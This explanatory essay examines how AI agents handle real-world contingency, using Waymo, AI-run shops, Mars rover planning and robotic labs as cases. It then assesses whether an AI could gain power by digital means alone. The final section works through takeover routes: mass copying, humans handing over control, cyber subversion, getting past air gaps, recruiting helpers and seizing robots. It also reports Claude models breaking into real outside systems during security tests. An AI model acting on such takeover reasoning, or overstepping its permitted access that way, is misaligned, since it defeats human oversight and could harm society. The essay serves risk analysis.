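Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It has compared its record over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with that of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured someone, regardless of fault, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have had roughly 1,025 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. Human drivers would have had about 58 of the serious crashes, while Waymo's cars had about three.

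This is the company's own analysis, but an independent study of an earlier period had a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) looked only at crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which took some judgement because companies also report much smaller bumps to the government. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers have, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The 68 and 82 percent figures don't conflict, because they describe different kinds of crash. However, Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed more often than people did in Austin.

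Neither study provides much evidence about very rare disasters. At the national rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. A widely shared video also showed one trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard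 to Public Safety’*. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides across the country, the second halt of the year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Fortune reported in November that, according to Waymo, these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not appear in the injury statistics. Even if some had caused crashes, an average can hide poor performance on a small share of the miles. Suppose freeways make up 5 percent of Waymo's miles, people crash at the same rate on freeways as on other roads, and Waymo's cars match that rate on freeways. If Waymo's cars crashed 86 percent less often than people on the other roads, the overall reduction would still be 82 percent.

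Surprises therefore became less common and now happen in different situations. The cars avoid most of the crashes that tired or distracted people have, which is a large gain. But most human drivers understand what a row of patrol cars across the lanes means, even if they have never seen one before. The construction zones also show a kind of common-cause failure, because Waymo's cars share their software. When one person drives into a closed lane, other drivers are no more likely to do the same, but a mistake by one Waymo car is evidence about all of them, so the department had good reason to stop the whole fleet. The shared software also means that one correction can repair every car.

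### A shop in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model runs a vending machine business. It then helped Anthropic try the same job in a real office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, which lasted about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, set prices, tracked stock and answered customers over the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

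The shop lost money, mostly through poor judgement. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking the cost. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. Customers also talked it into repeated discounts. When someone pointed out that a 25 percent employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, the model agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

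The difficulty came mostly from customers who enjoyed tricking the model and from details of the office that a simulation might leave out. For example, the model charged $3 for a can of cola next to an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Little of the difficulty involved physical contingency in the usual sense, since no storm delayed a delivery and the shop's refrigerator kept working.

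Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed several things at once. They used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools. The model could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

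This is good evidence that the early losses were avoidable, but it doesn't show how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the test had become easier.

Adding a second AI agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, did not help much. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, just as Ariane 5's backup unit shared the primary unit's flaw. Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large January delivery of onions in advance. A person had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

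The agent running the shop was also still easy to deceive. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

### The simulated version of the same job

Vending-Bench has become more realistic. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which the model negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, and deals with late or failed deliveries and refund requests. Andon Labs based the changes partly on its experience with real vending machines, much as the drone engineers fed recorded flights back into their simulator. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 over the year.

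Newer models do better in the simulation. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals from OpenAI and Google. In August 2026, Andon Labs tested three later models in a version where their machines competed on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the figures aren't directly comparable because a machine with rivals next to it has fewer customers. The models could email one another and began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

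Nobody can calculate a performance gap for this job from the published figures, because the models, tools and trial lengths differ. The figures do suggest where the simulation was too easy. A simulated customer who asks for a refund behaves the way the designers expected a difficult customer to behave. In the office, the shopkeeper faced a situation nobody had thought to simulate, when an employee persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

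### Larger shops

Andon Labs went from vending machines to stores and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market in San Francisco, with a three-year lease, $100,000 and an AI manager called Luna that runs on Claude. Luna hired the staff and chose the stock. It also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By September the money was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

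Luna made mistakes of perception and memory. In photos of the shop floor, it repeatedly took a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and someone had to remind it. The clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, and he also called Luna a decent manager.

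A café that opened in Stockholm the same month had an AI manager called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches because fresh ones were spoiling too quickly.

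The egg order is a good example of uncertainty that could have been removed but wasn't. Mona needed a list of the kitchen equipment and some knowledge of what ovens do to eggs in their shells. A language model surely has that knowledge, since it can explain the problem when asked, but Mona did not apply it when placing the order. A more capable model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to ask somebody whether the kitchen had a stove.

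The newest experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed the human helpers. Three models each invented and ran five real businesses, mostly small online services and printed goods. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser and email, and that the trial began on 30 November 2026.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
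|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 lost money, and the model with the smallest loss sold nothing and lost less only because it spent less. But 77 hours is a very short time for a new business, and many human founders would also have paid for advertising before they had any customers. The trial shows that current models can't reliably find paying customers in three days, but not whether they would have found them in a year or whether people under the same rules would have done better.

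### Two drives on Mars

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory can't steer a rover on Mars directly, because a signal can take about twenty minutes to arrive. They plan a route as a series of waypoints, send it and see the result later. A mistake can strand a rover permanently, as happened when Spirit drove into soft sand in 2009.

In December 2025, Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. It used orbital images and slope data to mark hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, built a route from ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised its plan. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

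Before anyone sent the plan, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, verifying more than 500,000 variables, including its expected positions, and reviewed the route themselves. JPL describes the route as made without input from human planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the engineers made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

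Claude had not seen those ground pictures. Studying the orbital images for longer might not have helped, just as Young's observer learned nothing about room B by watching room A. Giving Claude the ground pictures would probably have been enough.

The plan also left some decisions for the rover to make during the drive. Between waypoints, Perseverance scans the ground ahead and selects its own path around obstacles. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the options it evaluated on the second drive. The planner therefore only had to keep the rover out of places where local steering couldn't keep it safe, and did not need to know the position of every rock.

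Both drives succeeded, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability. Even if such plans failed 78 percent of the time, two in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. Human experts examined the whole route and made few corrections, which is more informative, because they would have changed more if they had seen more to worry about. The engineers expect the method to halve the time they spend planning, with people still checking for mistakes.

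### Laboratories that run themselves

Unlike a rover stuck in soft sand, a laboratory can repeat a failed experiment. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described in Nature the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that tried to make inorganic powders that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe based on published ones, and robots mixed the ingredients and heated them in a furnace. A machine then measured how the product scattered X-rays, and another program compared the pattern with the one expected for the target. If the product was wrong, the software proposed a new recipe.

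In 17 days the A-Lab reported making 41 of its 58 targets, or 71 percent. Only 37 percent of the 355 recipes it tried had worked, which means much of its success came from having several ways to make the same material. Slow reactions between ingredients were the most common obstacle among the 17 failures. The calculations had correctly predicted that a material would be stable, but a stable material may not form in a reasonable time.

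In a 2024 paper in PRX Energy, other chemists, including Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, reviewed the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also criticized the original predictions for assuming that every element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, when similar elements in real crystals often share positions at random. They thought about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

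Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the purpose was to show what a laboratory could do on its own. The robots did well on that narrower point, weighing, mixing and heating powders for more than two weeks, which is hard, repetitive work. The criticism matters more for a planner that relies on its own results. If the A-Lab had used its 41 successes to choose the next targets, the same mistaken reading could have misled it again, and further experiments of the same kind might never have exposed the error.

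Newer laboratories use a language model to choose the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments to make a common fluorescent protein more cheaply, and that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had run them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the protein cost 40 percent less to make than in the best earlier result. People still had to load the materials and help improve the procedures.

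This result is easier to trust than the A-Lab's first claims because a fluorescent protein glows, so a machine can directly measure how much of it there is. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that many tests in parallel can replace a slow series of single ones. The experiment shows that AI can use an automated laboratory very productively, but it used 36,000 mixtures for one protein, so it provides little evidence about how few tests AI could manage with.

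### Who noticed, and who put it right

The cases differ in what went wrong and in how far the mistake got before someone caught it.

| Case | Main trouble | Who caught or corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways | Unusual situations, such as closures and police traffic breaks | State regulator, which left the repair to Waymo |
| Office shop | Judgement, especially with pushy customers | Customers and staff, then new tools and procedures |
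| Store and café | Perception, memory and careless orders | Clerks and baristas |
| Mars drives | Missing ground-level pictures | Engineers, before the drive |
| A-Lab | Misread products and simplified predictions | Outside chemists, after publication |

Broken hardware is almost absent from this list, but this doesn't show that AI systems handle it well, because people did nearly all the physical work in the shops and kept the robots supplied in the protein experiments. In the archived post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna describes a checkout tool failing. The agent reported it to the humans in charge at once, because "I can't work around broken infrastructure". The cases are therefore much better evidence about planning than about repair.

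Noticing a mistake was often harder than correcting it. The baristas could stop the eggs from going into the oven because they were standing next to it. Nobody was in a similar position to catch the A-Lab's misreadings, and they were published. An AI without human helpers would need its own way of detecting wrong results, preferably one that doesn't share the fault that produced them. In the office shop, a second copy of the same model didn't work well as a check.

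It is harder to tell whether newer models do better at the same physical task, because the task rarely stays the same. Waymo's driving comes closest to a constant task. An earlier Waymo report, at about 170 million miles, also found 82 percent fewer injury crashes. Both reports are cumulative, so the cars must have done about as well over the latest 100 million miles as before. The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 to 95 percent, but that difference depends on a few crashes.

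Andon Labs kept choosing harder jobs. Once its agents could sell goods from a refrigerator without losing money in most weeks, it gave them a store, a café and then whole companies. Woods calls this tendency the law of stretched systems, and it explains why the reports from 2026 can sound as bad as those from 2025 even though the models had improved. A fairer test would put a current model in charge of the original refrigerator, with the original tools and new customers who also ask for free goods.

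## Whether an AI could gain power by digital means alone

The AI agents that ran shops and cafés in 2026 left every physical task to clerks and baristas. An AI seeking power could try the same arrangement on a larger scale, working through computers, money and communication while people handled physical work such as repairs. How far this would get it depends on its goal. To cause damage, it needs access to something people depend on. To gain influence, it needs people who will do what it asks. To hold power without human help, it needs machines that can generate electricity, make chips and repair one another.

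### A workforce of copies

Software has real advantages over helicopters. Failed attempts are usually cheap and private, and once a program works, a second copy costs almost nothing.

Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes builds its case on copying. It argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if each one were only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely. Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The computers that trained the system could then run copies of it for a total of

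$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}.$$

That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the United States armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply further. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

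The figures come from a rough forecast, but even if running a copy cost ten times as much, there would still be 30 million copies. It is less clear what all those copies could do. A million copies checking a plan may all miss the same mistake, as the two agents in Anthropic's office shop did. The copies would also compete with each other for income, because 300 million brilliant traders would all be looking for the same mispriced shares that could earn a single trader a fortune.

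One objection is that people could switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects them to find human allies who would hold property and servers on their behalf. Such a safe site, which he calls an "AI headquarters", could grow until governments hesitated to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

By then the route is no longer purely digital. The headquarters in Karnofsky's essay builds factories, robots and military equipment, although the essay also mentions taking over other people's equipment through their computers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

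### Power that people hand over

An AI might not have to seize power. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay MIRI published, argues that people will put AI systems in charge of companies and infrastructure because the systems are useful. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40 percent, and people soon come to expect such savings. Companies also want the most capable system available. The essay therefore predicts that the first system able to threaten humanity will already be running much of the economy.

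It gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AIs. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. If the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm can make far more trades and far more money.

The example assumes that the AI makes no disastrous mistakes. Suppose that the careful firm grows by 1 percent a month and the blind one by 2 percent, but that the blind firm has a 1 percent chance each month of an error that ruins it. After five years the careful firm is 1.8 times its original size. The blind firm is 3.3 times its original size if it has survived, but its chance of surviving is only 55 percent, so its average size, counting ruin as zero, is also 1.8 times the original. Checking can be worth the slower growth. But the blind firms still in business after five years would look like proof that it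 wasn't, much as the inspector of the Dee Bridge took reassurance from a row of bridges that were still standing.

According to the essay, people also probably wouldn't take control back in time. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down an AI that much of the world relied on would be far more expensive, and a hospital that saved twice as many lives with AI could hardly give it up. Governments that distrust each other would also have to agree that the shutdown was necessary.

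People sometimes take control back, as California did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. But a single state agency had the authority to impose that ban, and passengers could still get home another way. The essay's argument is stronger for a system with no substitute, such as one that balances a power grid, and for a system that several countries would have to switch off together.

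If people hand control to an AI, that solves most of its physical problems, at least for a while, because the people who want it to run will supply its electricity and replace its broken servers.

### Friction inside computers

An AI that tried to take control against people's wishes would probably have to break into their computers, and such operations have friction of their own. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), asks why hacking by governments has achieved so much less than experts predicted. A hacker secretly exploits weaknesses in someone else's system and turns the system against its owner, which Maschmeyer calls subversion. He argues that the hacker has to trade off three things:

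- speed, meaning how soon the operation produces an effect
- intensity, meaning how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches
- control over the target and over what happens to it.

In a hacking operation, more speed, power or control usually means less of the other two. Hackers who work quickly know less about the target and make more mistakes. Large operations are more likely to be noticed and harder to contain. An operation that is both powerful and precise can take years, as with Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which took about five years to develop.

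Maschmeyer tested this on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to groups sponsored by Russia.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers disrupted for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours | Workers switched to manual control |
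| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes | Some commands failed, and workers switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets disrupted | Its makers had restricted how it spread |

Only NotPetya had a measurable effect on the balance of power. It reduced Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5 percent, but it also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, and led the United States to sanction Russian intelligence officers. Ukraine did not change its policy towards the European Union.

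The attacks on the power grid show how the physical world can limit a digital operation. In the first, the hackers spent 14 months learning to operate the equipment, and workers undid the result in an afternoon and evening. In the second, the hackers sent meaningless commands because they had misunderstood how the equipment read addresses. As with the reality gap in robotics, the system they had prepared for differed from the one in the substation. Hackers can rehearse on a copy of the victim's software, but that copy leaves out the workers who know how to run the grid by hand.

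Five operations, four by the same group, are a small sample for testing a theory with three variables. The scoring is also debatable. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 attack as the most severe because of the damage it could have done, although it did less damage than the 2015 attack. Judged by results, the hackers gained nothing from the extra year, which looks more like a mistake than a trade-off.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs are real but objects that they are not unique to subversion. That seems right, since a builder also has to choose between speed, size and care. But the objection doesn't suggest that an AI would have an easier task, because it implies that working through computers doesn't avoid the ordinary difficulties of getting things done.

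Maschmeyer (2022) wrote in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. Taking power is an extremely important goal, but it need not be urgent unless the AI expects its developer to replace it soon.

Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try. Organisations also keep some critical systems physically disconnected from outside networks, a protection called an air gap. Weisiger holds that even a machine with general intelligence would have no reliable way around an air gap. According to *Set Sail For Fail?*, most recorded breaches involved a person carrying an infected storage device across the gap. A digital attacker therefore needs somebody on the other side to be careless or disloyal, and can't count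 on that happening at the right time.

### What more capable AI changes

Human hackers carried out all five of the Ukrainian operations, and an AI would not have the same weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber weapons have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not confidently predict what their operations would do, had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and could not assemble enough experts. An AI that could copy itself would have plenty of experts and no secrecy rules. It might also have read enough about electrical equipment to save most of those 14 months. Predicting the effects would still be hard, because they depend on details of the target that outsiders may not know.

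Defenders can use AI too. Maschmeyer (2025) argues in *Deception and Detection* that they will gain more from it than attackers will, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models are bad at, while defenders need to recognise patterns, which models do very well. Customers repeatedly fooled the agents in Anthropic's office shop, which is consistent with this argument. But those agents used models from 2025, and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. The claim that AI models are bad at deception could also go out of date quickly.

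In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, which illustrates how much the balance between attackers and defenders depends on who gets a new ability first and how fast they use it.

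Digital agents can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their environment was real.

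Damage is the goal, of the three, that an AI could most clearly achieve by digital means alone. Human hackers have already done a great deal of damage with NotPetya, a program that got out of their control. The trilemma also restrains a purely destructive attacker less than it restrains a government, because an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt can give up control and keep speed and intensity. An AI trying to survive would need to keep some control, since it would depend on the same networks and power stations as its victims. NotPetya cost Ukraine half a percent of a year's output, which is far less damage than it would take to stop a society from functioning.

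### Hired people and seized machines

Influence requires lasting cooperation, which an AI could try to win by persuasion or buy. Criminals have extorted money using only computers. According to *Set Sail For Fail?*, in 2021 a Brazilian meat-packing company paid hackers $11 million and the operator of an American oil pipeline paid $5 million. Honest business is harder for current models, judging by the 15 small companies they ran, which all lost money in their first 77 hours.

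Persuasion can probably achieve less than some takeover stories assume. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could make soldiers or officials act against their core interests, and expects people who suspect machine propaganda to resist more firmly. *Set Sail For Fail?* makes a similar point about Hitler, whose speeches worked partly because many Germans already felt humiliated by the outcome of the First World War. No speaker could have persuaded them to support a programme of making paperclips. But an AI could get a lot of help by offering people things they already want, such as profits or a good salary.

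Once the AI relies on people for physical work, its plan is again exposed to physical contingency. A hired driver's van may break down, a contractor may pour concrete in the rain, or a supplier may send the wrong part. The AI would have to learn about each problem from messages or photographs, which it might misread, as Luna did in its San Francisco shop.

The AI would also have to decide how much to tell its helpers. Suppose each person who knows the plan has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. With 100 such people, the plan has a 37 percent chance of staying secret for a year. With 500, the chance is less than 1 percent. Helpers who don't know the plan can't reveal it, but they also can't tell when it has gone wrong. Secrecy left Eagle Claw's pilots in a similar position when they flew into the dust.

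Machines seized by an AI can't reveal its plans as human helpers could, but they wear out. If an AI took over 10,000 delivery robots, 2 percent of the working ones broke down each week, and nobody repaired them, about 3,500 would still work after a year and about 1,200 after two. In practice, most would stop within a day or so, when their batteries ran down, unless the AI also controlled their charging stations. A seized fleet might be useful for a short operation but could not replace a workforce.

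None of this rules out influence. Companies and governments have always relied on people who make mistakes and vans that break down, and they manage by keeping spare capacity and trying again. An AI whose activities looked legal could do the same openly. If it also had the trust of the people it worked for, as in MIRI's essay, it could affect decisions about budgets, hiring and even laws without owning any machines. A digital-only route could therefore plausibly lead to a great deal of influence, but that influence would depend on people, who could withdraw it if they noticed a reason to and managed to agree.

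### Electricity, chips and repair

An AI that wiped out its technicians would soon lose its electricity, as the Understanding AI essay about Leo Szilard pointed out. In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation examined whether an AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that no scenario would make AI a conclusive extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

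The team did not expect nuclear war to cause extinction, because some people would probably survive and rebuild even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Engineered pandemics and the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases seemed capable of causing extinction, but only with great difficulty. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would also shut themselves off, so the AI would have to keep acting against them after society had collapsed.

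The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to support it.

Digital means could supply the third and perhaps part of the second, but not the fourth. Causing extinction is much harder than gaining power, though, and an AI could do terrible harm without coming close to causing it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the authority to make decisions.

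Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the decisive moment is the loss of control. An AI that had secure control of the world could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. This is a fair criticism of treating survivors' hiding places as lasting protection. But the AI would have to secure control first, and if its power stations needed human workers, it would still be vulnerable to those workers stopping.

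Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has tried to define the point at which that dependence ends. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. They would also need the factory know-how for each step.

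No major industry is close to running without people. A later post in Planned Obsolescence notes that if people stopped doing any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand still. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines could produce anything in an industry without people, however slowly. Cotra expects AI research to reach that point within a couple of years, and thought it might have already, but expects chip and electricity production to take longer.

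In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how much longer AI will need humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives that less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks poor software, which better AI could fix, is the main reason humanoid robots are not yet useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because the robots' hands are clumsy and their parts wear out.

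Suppose an AI population needed ten million working robots. If each robot lasted five years, factories would have to replace two million a year. If each lasted a week and nobody could repair it, they would have to replace 520 million a year. Companies now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Starting from 10,000 and doubling every year, production would pass two million in about eight years and 520 million in about 16. On these assumptions, only the durable robots would fit Cotra's timetable, though robots that could repair each other would narrow the difference.

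Cotra also mentions that very intelligent systems might skip most of the robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Developing such machines would require laboratory work, so this route would also be physical.

An AI therefore could not, almost by definition, hold power without human help by digital means alone, because it would need factories and robots. It could use digital means to pay for them, but it would then have to make them work and deal with breakdowns and poor yields.

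Cotra considers it plausible that an AI could hold power while still depending on people. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it can't automate. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

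The number of workers an AI depends on matters because workers can refuse to cooperate. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and measure how that number changes. Lee expects it to stay high for a long time because people have to work at the mine in Chile and climb telephone poles. If an AI needed only a few thousand workers, it might find enough who were willing to help or afraid to refuse. If it needed tens of millions, a strike by a small part of them, such as power station workers, could be enough to shut it down.
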